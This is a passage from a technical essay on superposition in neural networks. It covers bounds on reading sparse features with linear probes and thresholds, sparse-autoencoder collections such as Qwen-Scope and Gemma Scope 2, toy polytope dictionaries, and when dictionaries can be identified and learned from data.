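Basis pursuit and matching pursuit solve a new problem for every activation vector. A neuron in the network's next layer, a unit in a sparse autoencoder's encoder and a linear probe (a detector trained for one chosen property) can each only take one inner product with h, add a bias and apply a cut-off. If only an optimization method can recover a feature, all three will misread it.

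Some papers estimate that the number of dimensions needed for one-step reading grows like k², and others that it grows like k log n. Shi and colleagues point out that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, distributions of feature strengths or permitted errors. These estimates differ mainly because some require the reading to work for every set of k active features, and others only for typical sets.

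### Reading every set of active features

Suppose that at most k features are active, with strengths between −1 and 1. Garg and colleagues count the features as linearly accessible if fixed probes b_1, …, b_n satisfy

|⟨b_i, h⟩ − x_i| < ε

for every feature i and every such x. They call the search for suitable directions and probes linear compressed sensing. Up to constants that depend on ε, they prove that k² log n dimensions are enough and that (k²/log k)·log(n/k) are necessary. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with d. But d must grow almost with the square of k, whereas nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(n/k) dimensions.

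The upper bound uses each direction as its own probe. If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features cause interference below ε. Random directions have overlaps this small once d reaches about 4k² ln n/ε². For a million features with 20 active and an error of 1/2, that is about 88,000 dimensions.

The lower bound holds for all directions and all probes. The table C = BᵀW of inner products between probes and directions has diagonal entries close to 1 and rank at most d. Two features clash if the probe of one overlaps the direction of the other by more than ε/k. If d is too small, Alon's rank bound applies to every sufficiently large part of the table, so any n/(4k + 1) features include a clashing pair. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of edges in a graph where every group of vertices of a given size contains an edge, so there are at least 2kn clashing pairs. Some probe therefore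 overlaps at least 2k directions by more than ε/k, and at least k of these overlaps have the same sign. When those k features are active at full strength, the interference exceeds ε.

The proof requires ε to be above √5·k^1.5/√n, which is 0.2 for 20 active features among a million.

Applying a threshold to the linear reading doesn't change the order of growth. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either on or off, where the reading only has to exceed a threshold exactly when the feature is on. Adding a bias and then applying any increasing activation function can do no better than such a threshold.

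### Orthogonal to the probes, not to the other directions

The earlier example of "cat" and "happy" extends to a whole dictionary, in which all the directions can be almost parallel. To see this, take nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_1, …, c_n and add two more unit vectors, p and q, that are perpendicular to each other and to all the rest. Let

w_i = c_i + 3p and b_i = c_i + 3q.

The inner product of b_i with w_j then equals that of c_i with c_j, so the probes work as well as they would for the original vectors. Yet any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and each feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with its own probe. Garg and colleagues use a similar construction in which p and q are only nearly perpendicular to the other vectors, though making them exactly perpendicular requires just two extra dimensions.

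Coherence is a poor predictor of how many active features can be read from such a dictionary. At a coherence of 0.9, the conditions in the previous section guarantee recovery of only one active feature, although a single linear step can read many at once.

However, if we scale the feature directions to length 1, the probes have length 10 and amplify unrelated noise tenfold. Garg and colleagues prove that a probe can point far from its feature's direction only if the probe or the direction is long. If neither is longer than γ, their cosine similarity is at least (1 − ε)/γ², where ε is the permitted error. When all lengths are 1 and ε is tiny, each probe must nearly coincide with its direction, so different directions must be nearly orthogonal. Linear reading therefore requires near-orthogonality only when the probes must be short.

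In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder's rows are probes and the decoder's columns are feature directions. The two sets can differ greatly even when linear reading is perfect, and neither has to be the "true" one.

### A condition we can compute

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study on/off features and the reader ReLU(WᵀWx + b), in which each direction is its own probe. The reader succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. For unit-length directions, two extreme cases decide whether a bias for feature i exists:

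- Feature i is off, and the k features with the largest positive overlaps with it are on. Its reading is then P_i, the sum of those overlaps.
- Feature i is on, together with the k − 1 features whose overlaps with it are most negative. Its reading is then 1 − N_i, where N_i is the sum of the absolute values of those overlaps.

A threshold fits between the two readings if and only if

P_i + N_i < 1.

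If this condition holds for every i, the reader succeeds on every set of at most k features. If it fails for any i, no choice of biases works. We can check the condition by sorting each row of the Gram matrix, which is much easier than checking the null space property. Ivanitskiy and colleagues write k(W) for the largest k for which the condition holds for every i.

In the colour triangle, every overlap is −1/2, so P_i is 0 and N_i is (k − 1)/2. The condition holds for two active colours and fails for three. It assumes that every active feature has strength 1, so it doesn't cover the earlier example of the orange (1, 0.4, 0). One-step reading missed the green there because the red subtracts 0.5 from the green's reading, which is more than the green's own 0.4. If strengths can lie anywhere between s and 1, the right-hand side of the condition becomes s. One-step reading can therefore miss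 faint features when strong ones are active, even without noise, whereas basis pursuit recovers faint features whenever the null space property holds.

A simpler number, k′(W), bounds k(W). It is the largest k for which every k × k block of the Gram matrix is strictly diagonally dominant, or equivalently, for which the Babel function satisfies μ₁(k − 1) < 1. The bounds are ⌊k′(W)/2⌋ ≤ k(W) ≤ k′(W).

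The condition holds whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, because P_i + N_i is at most (2k − 1)μ. So whenever coherence guarantees that basis pursuit works, one inner product and a threshold also find the active features, provided that they are equally strong. The same is true whenever Tropp's condition on the Babel function holds. For on/off features, these guarantees therefore don't show that solving an optimization problem has any advantage.

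For equiangular tight frames with n > d + 1, the coherence condition is exact. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the signs in the Gram matrix are balanced enough for some feature to have both k positive and k − 1 negative overlaps, all of size μ. The largest k is then about √d/2 when n is much larger than d. This square-root bound is a real limit on one-step reading, whereas for basis pursuit it only limited what could be proved from overlaps. It does not apply to the simplex, whose overlaps can all be negative, so one linear step can read d active features there.

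In the paper's example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, the coherence is 1/7 and k(W) is 3. A threshold of 6/7 is still enough to read six active features correctly in the illustration, but this set is favourable because each active feature has positive overlaps with at least three of the other five.

For Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that with at least 90% probability, when n ≥ d ≥ 100,

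½√(d/ln(40n²)) ≤ k′(W) ≤ (3/2)√(5d),

with the lower bound rounded down and the upper bound rounded up. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that only places k′(W) between 5 and 215. We can narrow this down for k(W). Adding up the failure probabilities of all possible sets guarantees that six active features pass. With eight, even a typical feature has overlaps large enough to violate the condition. So k(W) is 6 or 7.

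The polynomial construction does better. With q = 64 and r = 3, it has 16.8 million directions in 4,096 dimensions, and their overlaps lie between 0 and 3/64. Because no overlap is negative, the condition reduces to 3k/64 < 1, which allows 21 active features. With that many active, however, the threshold may have to lie between 63/64 and 1, so very little noise can cause errors.

We can also limit what any other dictionary could achieve, with any probes. Scale the probes so that the table C has ones on its diagonal. In each row, the k largest positive entries and the k − 1 most negative ones must again total less than 1 in absolute value. None of the remaining entries can then exceed 1/(k − 1) in absolute value, and the squares in the row, including the diagonal, add up to less than 2 + n/(k − 1)². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a table of rank d with ones on its diagonal has squares that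 total at least n²/d. Therefore

d > n/(2 + n/(k − 1)²).

When n is much larger than k², reading every set of k features out of n in one linear step requires roughly d > (k − 1)², where d is the number of dimensions. For example, with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, no one-step reader works for every set of more than 65 features.

This argument also repairs a gap in the proof of Garg and colleagues' threshold theorem. They state the theorem for k up to √n, but Alon's bound applies to the parts of the table in their proof only if k²(4k + 1) < n, which for a million features means at most 62 active ones. The sum of squares covers the remaining values of k, up to √n.

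### Reading typical sets

A threshold fails only when many active features push the same reading in the same direction, and few sets of features do this in a random dictionary. If k features are active at strength 1, the interference at each reading is roughly normal with standard deviation √(k/d). The threshold must separate k active readings centred on 1 from n − k inactive readings centred on 0.

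The lowest of k normal values lies about √(2 ln k) standard deviations below the mean, and the highest of n − k values lies about √(2 ln(n − k)) above it. The two groups stay apart if

d > k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))².

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is a sharp threshold for Gaussian directions and random active sets as the problem grows. When n = k⁴, the second square root is about twice the first, so the requirement is 18k ln k dimensions. Inactive features outnumber active ones and produce more extreme readings, so the best cut-off is above 1/2. A cut-off at exactly 1/2 raises the requirement to 8k ln n, which is 32k ln k when n = k⁴.

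For k = 1,024 and n = k⁴, about 1.1 trillion features, the formula gives about 128,000 dimensions. Li and colleagues simulated this case by sampling only the extreme readings, because the full dictionary is too large to store. With 164,032 dimensions, they read every feature correctly in 4,056 of 4,096 draws. By the sum-of-squares bound, reading every possible set correctly would take more than a million dimensions.

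A layer needs more dimensions to compute with features than to only read them. Li and colleagues find that computing the logical AND of every pair of features in one step requires 50k ln k dimensions when n = k⁴, if all pairs use the same rule. The cut-off must then fall below the sum of two low active readings and above the sum of a high active reading and a high inactive one.

If the strengths vary, a simpler bound is available. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the active set first and then draws the directions at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, all n readings are within ε of the true strengths if the strengths are at most 1 in absolute value and

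d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ).

For ε = 1/2 the leading term is 8k ln n, the same as for a cut-off at 1/2. Here we fix the active set before drawing the dictionary, but the result also applies when we draw one dictionary and keep it. If the failure rate for each set, averaged over dictionaries, is at most 1%, then at least 90% of dictionaries fail on no more than 10% of sets.

Vompa compared a normal approximation of the failure rate with simulations of up to 24 active features, 4,096 total features and 512 dimensions, using 40,000 trials per setting. The two converged as failures became rare. Rescaling activation vectors to a fixed length, as language models do, doesn't help separate the readings because it scales signal and interference by the same factor.

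Training doesn't draw directions at random, so a guarantee for a given dictionary would be more useful. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove one for features that are active independently with probability k/n. Each bias subtracts 1/2 and the average interference at that reading. For a unit-length tight frame, the reader finds the whole active set with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≤ d·(1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6).

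When μ is well below 1/log n, this allows k of order d/log n, far above √d for large d.

At the widths of real models, the improvement is small or absent. With a million features, δ = 1%, and the lowest coherence that the Welch bound permits, the theorem covers an average of 16 active features in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than the 32 that the coherence condition guarantees for every set. In 12,288 dimensions it covers 62, compared with 56. Random directions have coherences of about 0.11 and 0.06 at these widths, which make the right-hand side negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The simulations suggest that one linear step can still read the features in this case, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

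### Why k² and k log n are both right

The two growth rates apply to the same reader but assume different ways of choosing the active features. If someone can choose them after seeing a random dictionary, they can pick the k features that overlap most with one probe, and the interference grows in proportion to k. If the choice ignores the dictionary, the overlaps have mixed signs and the interference grows like √k. Since overlaps shrink like 1/√d, the dimension needed to limit the interference grows like k² in the first case and k in the second, apart from logarithms.

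The table below compares the results for a million features in 4,096 dimensions. The entries for typical sets assume random directions, and for the two one-step entries among them, all million readings must be right on 99% of draws.

| What the reader must find | Sets it must handle | Dictionary | Largest number of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths to within 0.1, in one linear step | Typical | Random | 1 |
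| On or off, in one step with a threshold | Every | Random | 6 or 7 |
| On or off, in one step with a threshold | Every | Polynomial construction | At least 21 |
| On or off, in one step with a threshold | Every | Any, with any probes | At most 65 |
| On or off, in one step with a threshold | Typical | Random | About 46 |
| Exact non-negative strengths, by ℓ1 minimization | Typical | Random | About 420 |

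If a random dictionary has to work only for typical sets of active features, rather than every set, the limit rises from 6 or 7 active features to about 46. The difference is less clear for the best possible dictionary. With a million features, of which k are active, reading typical sets takes about 66 × k dimensions, and reading every set takes at least about k². The requirement for every set is therefore known to be larger only when more than about 66 features are active. At this width, the lower bound doesn't rule out a carefully arranged dictionary that works for every set of about 46 active features, while a random one works only for typical sets of that size.

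Reading a feature's strength is much harder than deciding whether the feature is on. The error in a typical reading is about √(k/d), so a tolerance of 0.1 needs 25 times as many dimensions as a tolerance of 0.5. A cut-off such as a ReLU can sometimes remove this error. For the earlier pair of opposite features in one dimension, the share of variance that a ReLU leaves unexplained goes to zero as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues note that every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of the variance unexplained in this case. The lower bound for thresholds still holds, because it concerns how d must grow when a reader has to handle every set of k features.

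Average accuracy is a much weaker standard than any in the table. Li and colleagues prove that the expected share of wrong decisions goes to zero whenever d/k grows without limit, regardless of the number of features. In one of their cases, a layer that computes the AND of every pair made at least one error on 85% of draws, yet the expected share of wrong outputs was below 10⁻²¹. A probe can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on average even when the full list of readings usually contains at least one error.

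Whether typical-case theory applies to a real model depends on the overlaps among features that actually occur together, which neither coherence nor k(W) measures. The features a text activates are neither a random set nor one chosen by an adversary. If overlaps were unrelated to meaning, a text would rarely activate many features that all shift one reading in the same direction. But training can give related concepts similar directions, as it did in the toy models. In Vompa's example, the overlap between "Christmas" and "December" strengthens both readings when the concepts occur together, but reading "Christmas in July" correctly requires telling them apart.

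### Reading more than once

A standard sparse autoencoder with a ReLU encoder is a one-step reader, so the lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to it no matter how well training chooses its probes. Some encoders instead keep the k largest readings, which amounts to setting a new threshold for each input. This helps little when the directions are random. Li and colleagues show that below their dimension requirement, the readings of active and inactive features overlap, so no common threshold can separate them.

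An encoder can get past this limit by reading repeatedly. Vompa proposes an encoder that makes a first estimate, subtracts the activation vector it implies, reads the remainder and corrects the estimate, keeping only the k largest entries each time. The best method depended on how the feature strengths were distributed. Subtracting the strongest features one at a time worked best on language-model activations, where strengths fall off steeply, and its advantage was smaller on the flatter activations of vision models. This fits the condition P_i + N_i < s, because removing a strong feature also removes its interference with faint ones.

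Language models can also read features in several steps, since each layer works on the output of the one before. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the architecture of these models, can carry out iterative sparse decoding, and infers that they could store features too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to read. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

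## Packings and polytopes put to the tests

In a random packing of 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, no two directions overlap by much more than 0.10, while in a dictionary of antipodal pairs, the two directions in each pair overlap completely. The coherence condition therefore guarantees recovery of up to five active features with the random packing, but guarantees none with the antipodal pairs. On typical inputs, both dictionaries allow recovery of many more.

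### A random packing of 65,536 directions

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a collection of sparse autoencoders that the Qwen Team trained on its own language models. Some of them have n = 65,536 directions in d = 4,096 dimensions, or 16 directions per dimension.

The overlap of two random directions is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096 = 1/64. The packing has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 2.1 billion. A normal variable lands more than 6.2 standard deviations from its mean about once in two billion draws, so the largest overlap is about 6.2/64, or 0.10. The coherence condition then requires

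k < (1 + 1/0.10)/2 = 5.5,

which allows five active features. The Babel function does slightly better, because no direction has many overlaps this large. Adding up the failure probabilities of all possible sets, as before, shows that it guarantees at least six.

Careful placement can raise the limit, but not far. The Welch bound gives

1/μ² ≤ d(n − 1)/(n − d) = 4,096 × 65,535/61,440 = 4,369.

So μ is at least 0.0151, 1/μ is at most 66.1, and the coherence condition can guarantee recovery of at most 33 active features at this size. No arrangement meets the Welch bound exactly here, because 1/μ would have to be an odd integer, and 66.1 isn't one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recall that this requirement applies to any equiangular tight frame with n > d + 1 and n ≠ 2d. But sixteen orthonormal bases built from Kerdock codes come close. Vectors from different bases overlap by exactly 1/64 in absolute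 value, which guarantees recovery of up to 32 active features.

The random packing has a k(W) of 7 or 8 for on/off features and a one-step reader. The same sum of failure probabilities shows that seven active features pass the test P_i + N_i < 1. With nine, the relevant overlaps of a typical direction total about 1.03, so the test fails.

### The same packing on typical sets

The numbers are far larger for ℓ1 minimization on random sets of active features. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, derived the threshold given earlier by counting the faces of a polytope that survive a random projection from n dimensions to d. For this packing, it is about

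k = d/(2 ln(n/d)) = 4,096/(2 × 2.77) ≈ 739.

This is a leading-order formula, so it needs checking at n = 16d. The exact threshold there is about 670 active features if strengths can have either sign and about 830 if they can't be negative. The formula is off by at most about 12%.

Donoho and Tanner also give a formula for the point up to which every face survives, so that ℓ1 minimization recovers every set:

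k = d/(2e·ln(n/(d√π))) ≈ 342.

This estimate is much less reliable because it approaches the true threshold slowly and from above. At n = 2d it gives 1.52d, which is more active features than dimensions, while the true threshold is 0.089d. For the packing here, 342 is too high by an unknown amount.

One-step reading of typical sets falls between these extremes. With 50 active on/off features and the best threshold, the normal approximation from the previous section predicts a completely correct list on about 99% of draws. With 100 active features, it predicts about two errors per input among the 65,536 decisions.

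### Why the random-support theorem gives nothing here

The theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues for randomly active features gave no guarantee for a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and it gives none for 65,536 either. At a coherence of 0.10 and a failure probability of 1%, it allows an average of

k ≤ d·(1/(8 ln(2n/0.01)) − μ/6) = 4,096 × (0.0076 − 0.0167)

active features, which is negative. A random packing isn't exactly tight, but correcting for that doesn't change the sign.

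At the Welch bound, the second term falls to 0.0025, and the theorem allows an average of 4,096 × 0.0051, or about 21, active features. That is fewer than the coherence condition would guarantee for every set. Even at the Welch bound, the part of the theorem on output accuracy gives no guarantee for permitted errors below 0.33, and for a permitted error of 0.5 it covers an average of only 2.6 active features.

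The trouble is in the proof, which uses Bernstein's inequality. This inequality limits the chance of large interference using two quantities: the variance of the interference and the largest contribution that a single feature could make. Suppose the features become so rare that the variance vanishes. The bound on the total failure probability is then still

2n·exp(−3/(4μ)),

which is about 72 for μ = 0.10. But in this limit no feature is ever active and the reader is always right. So the theorem's silence about the random packing is no evidence against the packing.

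### How many features sparse autoencoders use

The autoencoders of this size in *Qwen-Scope* keep the 50 or 100 largest readings on each input. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, whose autoencoders have about 16,000 to a million columns. Their training penalizes departures from a target of 10, 50, 100 or 150 active features, depending on the autoencoder. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes 10 to 20 active features as small, 30 to 60 as medium and 60 to 150 as large.

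Both settings in Qwen-Scope exceed 33, the most the coherence condition could allow for any dictionary with 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. They are also well below the 670 or more that ℓ1 minimization typically recovers from random directions. Qwen-Scope's largest autoencoders exceed the coherence limit by a wider margin. They have about 131,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions and keep 100 active, while the coherence condition could allow at most 23. Donoho and Tanner's formula for typical sets gives about 246.

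These comparisons don't show whether the autoencoders work. Researchers choose the number of active features before training, so it doesn't measure how many features the language model uses. The ℓ1 estimates also assume random directions and random active sets, and either assumption may not hold in a trained model.

The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso is a more informative test because its answers are known. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. The directions have a coherence of at least 0.15, so the coherence condition guarantees recovery of at most three active features. Even a packing at the Welch bound would raise that guarantee to only 14.

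Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using examples labeled with the feature's true activity. The probes reached an average F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no missed features and no false detections. Their average accuracy was 0.9998, or about 0.8 errors per input across the 4,096 features. Correlations may have helped the probes, since features that occur together can help predict each other. Still, a single linear step recovered ten times as many active features as the coherence condition allows, with few errors. A dictionary that fails the condition may therefore work well on most inputs.

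The best sparse autoencoder scored only 0.88 on the same benchmark. The linear probes scored higher, so interference between directions cannot explain the whole shortfall.

### The five polytopes

The small polytopes from the toy models can be tested exactly. All directions in the table have unit length, and the square antiprism has its squares at heights ±1/√3. The "Signed codes" column gives the largest k that satisfies the spark condition, k < spark/2, when strengths can be positive or negative and of any size. The coherence condition gives the same k as the spark condition for each of the five shapes. The last two columns cover on/off features, first for the one-step reader and then for any decoder.

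| Shape | Coherence | Spark | k for signed codes | k(W), one step | k for on/off features, any decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 0.33 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 0.81 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Square antiprism | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The antipodal pair fails for signed codes even with one active feature, because strength 1 on one direction and strength −1 on its opposite give the same activation vector. Requiring non-negative strengths removes this ambiguity.

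The antipodal pair and the tetrahedron, like the triangle, have no positive overlaps, so only N_i matters. For the pair, N_i = k − 1, which is below 1 only for k = 1. For the tetrahedron, N_i = (k − 1)/3, which is below 1 up to k = 3.

In the pentagon, P_i + N_i is 0.31 with one active feature, and the test succeeds. With two, it is 0.62 + 0.81 = 1.43, and the test fails. For example, if two features that aren't neighbours are active, each has a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has a readout of 0.62.

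In the square antiprism, the sum is 0.33 with one active feature. With two, it is 0.67 + 0.80 = 1.47, so k(W) is 1. The version with equal edges also fails with two active features.

These two failures are of different kinds, as the last column shows. In the antiprism, two opposite corners of a square add up to the same vector as the other two corners, so no decoder can tell the two pairs of features apart. In the pentagon, the 32 ways to switch five features on or off all give different sums, except that "all on" and "all off" both give zero. A decoder that looked up the activation vector in a list of these 31 sums would therefore recover up to four active features exactly, although the one-step reader can handle only one.

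One-step reading is harder when feature strengths vary, as they do in the toy models. If strengths lie between s and 1, the sum P_i + N_i must stay below s, so two active features in a triangle require s above 0.5. A pentagon requires s above 0.31 even for one active feature, because the same bias must suppress the neighbours of a strong feature and let a weak feature through. One-step reading works at any strength for a single active feature in an antipodal pair.

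### Products of polytopes

Directions in different factors of a tegum product are orthogonal, so the sums P_i and N_i for a direction involve only its own factor. The whole dictionary passes the test exactly when every factor does, and k(W) is the smallest value among the factors. The dictionary's coherence is the largest among the factors, and its spark is the smallest.

Repeating a polytope across more dimensions doesn't raise k(W). A dictionary of 4,096 antipodal pairs in 4,096 dimensions has a k(W) of 1, the same as a single pair. A product of 2,048 triangles in the same space holds 6,144 features and has a k(W) of 2. A triangular bipyramid has a k(W) of 1 because it contains an antipodal pair. By contrast, 8,192 random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a coherence of about 0.09, which guarantees recovery of six active features.

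### Antipodal pairs with random activity

The value of 1 for antipodal pairs describes the worst case, when both members of a pair are active. Suppose instead that k of the n = 2d features are active and that chance determines which ones. A given pair has both members active with probability

k(k − 1)/(2d(2d − 1)) ≈ k²/(4d²).

There are d pairs, so the expected number of these collisions is about k²/(4d). If there are none, the ReLU reader recovers every strength exactly. If a pair collides, h contains only the difference between the two strengths, so no decoder can recover both.

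The chance of exact recovery is therefore about exp(−k²/(4d)), as in the birthday problem. It is high as long as k is well below 2√d, which is 128 for d = 4,096:

| Active features out of 8,192 | Expected collisions | Chance of exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 54% |
| 128 | 0.99 | 37% |
| 200 | 2.43 | 8% |

A dictionary with a coherence of 1, the worst possible value, thus allows exact recovery of 50 active features on most inputs. When recovery isn't exact, most of the features are still recovered correctly. With 100 active features, collisions spoil about 1.2 on average.

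Triangles do even better with on/off features, because a triangle fails only when all three of its features are active. With 2,048 triangles in 4,096 dimensions, the expected number of failures is about k³/(6.75d²). For 100 active features this is 0.009, so one-step reading succeeds on about 99% of inputs. However, the dictionary is smaller, with 6,144 features instead of 8,192.

If the decoder can solve an optimization problem, random directions are far better than antipodal pairs. At n = 2d, the earlier threshold of 0.558d for non-negative features is about 2,286 active features in 4,096 dimensions. With that many active in a dictionary of antipodal pairs, about 319 pairs would have both features active, and a better decoder wouldn't help.

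All these figures assume that features are active independently. Changing which features occur together can change how often the ReLU reader fails, even though the dictionary, its coherence and its k(W) stay the same. If the two members of each pair never occur together, as with the anticorrelated features that Elhage and colleagues found in opposite positions, there are no collisions and the reader is exact on every input, with up to d active features. If the members always occur together, the reader fails whenever either is active.

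### Low loss and low coherence

Combining the standard basis with a Hadamard matrix gives 8,192 directions in 4,096 dimensions, as many as antipodal pairs give. Both dictionaries are tight frames and give every feature half a dimension. But the Hadamard dictionary's coherence of 1/64 guarantees recovery of 32 signed features on every input, while antipodal pairs don't guarantee recovery of even one.

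The toy model's loss can still be lower for the antipodal pairs. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1. The antipodal dictionary reproduces the input without error. In the Hadamard dictionary, the active direction overlaps with all 4,096 directions of the other basis, and about half of these overlaps are positive. Without a bias, about 2,048 inactive features get a false reading of 1/64, and the squared errors add up to about 0.5. Removing these errors requires a small negative bias and longer directions, as in the pentagon.

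Training minimizes the average loss over inputs. A large overlap adds little to this average if the two features rarely occur together or if the ReLU removes the error. Coherence depends only on the size of the largest overlap, whatever its sign and however often it causes an error. A network with a low loss may therefore have a very high coherence, and lowering the coherence could raise the loss.

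A similar gap exists between reconstructing the activation vector h and recovering the features x. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested sparse autoencoders that choose their active features by matching pursuit instead of a single linear step. These autoencoders reconstructed the benchmark's activation vectors better than any other type, but their learned directions matched the true features poorly. Packing the same 16,384 features into fewer dimensions improved the reconstructions further and worsened the match. The true directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, which gives a flexible encoder more ways to rebuild a vector from the wrong directions.

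## What it takes to learn the directions from data

Suppose now that we have only a collection of activation vectors and must learn both W and the feature strengths from them. Nearly orthogonal directions help some learning algorithms, but the data must also contain the features in varied combinations, however the directions are arranged.

### Order, scale and sign

Some properties of W cannot be determined from the data. Renumbering the features doesn't change any activation vector. Neither does doubling the length of a direction while halving its feature's strengths, or reversing a direction while changing the sign of its feature's strengths. If all directions have length one and no strength is negative, only the numbering remains undetermined. A dictionary is identifiable if every dictionary that fits the data with equally sparse codes differs from it only by these changes.

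A dictionary can give every data point a unique code and still not be identifiable from the data, as the two dictionaries for colour mixtures showed. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, give another example, with three independent directions in three dimensions and two active features. Every activation vector then lies on one of three planes, each containing two of the directions. Their data are nine points, one on each line where one of these planes crosses one of the three planes of a second dictionary. Every plane contains three of the points. Both dictionaries fit the data exactly, and each gives every point a unique code because its directions are independent. The example refutes an earlier theorem by Georgiev and colleagues, which implied that three such points per plane are always enough to identify the dictionary. A tenth point on a plane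 of one dictionary, away from the crossings, rules out the other dictionary.

### How much data fixes the dictionary

Hillar and Sommer proved that enough data can determine W if every set of 2k columns of W is linearly independent, which is the spark condition. A single set of k·C(n,k)² sparse codes produces activation vectors that determine any such W, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The only requirements on a rival dictionary are that it has n columns and gives each vector a code with at most k active features.

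The proof uses k·C(n,k) samples from each possible active set, with strengths chosen so that any k samples from the same set are independent. Suppose a second dictionary also fits the samples. It has only C(n,k) possible active sets, so at least k of the samples from any one original set S must share an active set in the second dictionary. These k samples span the same k-dimensional space as the directions in S, so k columns of the second dictionary span it too. Since this holds for every S, the two dictionaries generate the same k-dimensional spaces, and the intersections of these spaces give the individual directions. With k = 2, for example, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only in the line of feature 1.

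This argument does not depend on the size of the overlaps, but it requires many samples, 43,200 even for ten features with three active. Hillar and Sommer also proved that k + 1 random samples from each active set determine a given W with probability one, which reduces the number in this example to 480.

Both counts require every possible active set to occur. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that far fewer sets can be enough. The sets must have what they call the singleton intersection property: for each feature, the active sets that contain it have no other feature in common. If we arrange the features in a circle, the n sets of k consecutive features have this property. If k = √n, we can place the features in a square grid and use only its rows and columns. A hundred features with ten active then need 20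 different active sets, out of about 17 trillion possible.

Each set must still supply (k − 1)·C(n,k) + 1 samples, because a rival dictionary could use a different active set for almost every sample. For the circular arrangement, this gives a total of n(k − 1)·C(n,k) + n:

| Samples that are enough | n = 10, k = 3 | n = 100, k = 5 | n = 65,536, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen codes, every active set, any W | 43,200 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10³⁵⁴ |
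| Random codes, every active set, a given W | 480 | 5 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁷⁸ |
| Chosen codes, n active sets, any W | 2,410 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸³ |

Nobody has shown that learning needs so many samples. In simulations with small collections of active sets, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the guaranteed number was almost always enough for the key step of their proof. The 100-feature test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues needed only about a thousand samples.

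Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers noisy data, where errors in the learned directions grow in proportion to the noise. It applies as well to alternative dictionaries with too many columns, which a sparse autoencoder may have. If each feature belongs to r of the active sets, a dictionary with e extra columns must still contain at least n − (r − 1)e of the n true directions, as long as e is less than n/(r − 1). With 100 features in a grid, r is 2, so a dictionary with 110 columns contains at least 90 of the true directions. In the circular arrangement with ten active features, r is 10, so a dictionary of the same size is only guaranteed to contain at least 10.

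The theorem allows some violations of the spark condition because it only requires the combined directions of any two active sets that occur to be independent. In one example, six features in five dimensions occur only in neighbouring pairs around a circle. The sixth direction is the sum of the first, third and fifth, so these four are dependent and the spark condition fails for k = 2. The data still determine all six directions.

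### Algorithms and local minima

An identifiable dictionary may still be hard to find. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, gave an algorithm that provably finds it in polynomial time when coherence is low. It begins by taking the inner product of two activation vectors:

⟨h, h′⟩ = Σ_p Σ_q x_p x′_q ⟨w_p, w_q⟩.

If two inputs share no active feature, every term in the inner product of their activation vectors contains a small overlap between feature directions, and random signs make the terms largely cancel. A large inner product therefore indicates a shared feature. The algorithm links all such pairs and looks for large overlapping clusters, each containing the inputs on which one feature is active. Within a cluster, the activation vectors vary most along that feature's direction, which gives a first estimate of that direction.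 Alternating between estimating the codes and estimating the dictionary then quickly improves accuracy.

In terms of the coherence μ, this works for k up to a constant times 1/(μ log d), if k is also at most of order n^(2/5). The strengths must average zero and be bounded away from zero when a feature is active. Another theorem by Arora and colleagues doesn't require the zero average, so it suits non-negative strengths better. It requires k to be below roughly 1/√μ, and the learned directions are only within about k√μ of the true ones, which makes them useless when k is near that limit.

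Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, studied the objective that practical sparse-coding software minimizes, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total absolute strength. They proved that this objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary if the Babel function satisfies μ₁(k) ≤ 1/4, n is at most of order d², and there are about d·n³ samples. This doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will reach that minimum. They also list the conditions for other results, including two algorithms by Agarwal and colleagues.

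The next table applies these conditions to 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions. It compares the random packing, which has a coherence of 0.10, with the sixteen orthonormal bases built from Kerdock codes, which have a coherence of 1/64. The figures are only rough because they assume that all unspecified constants equal one.

| Result | Strengths of active features | Largest k, random | Largest k, Kerdock | Samples, random |
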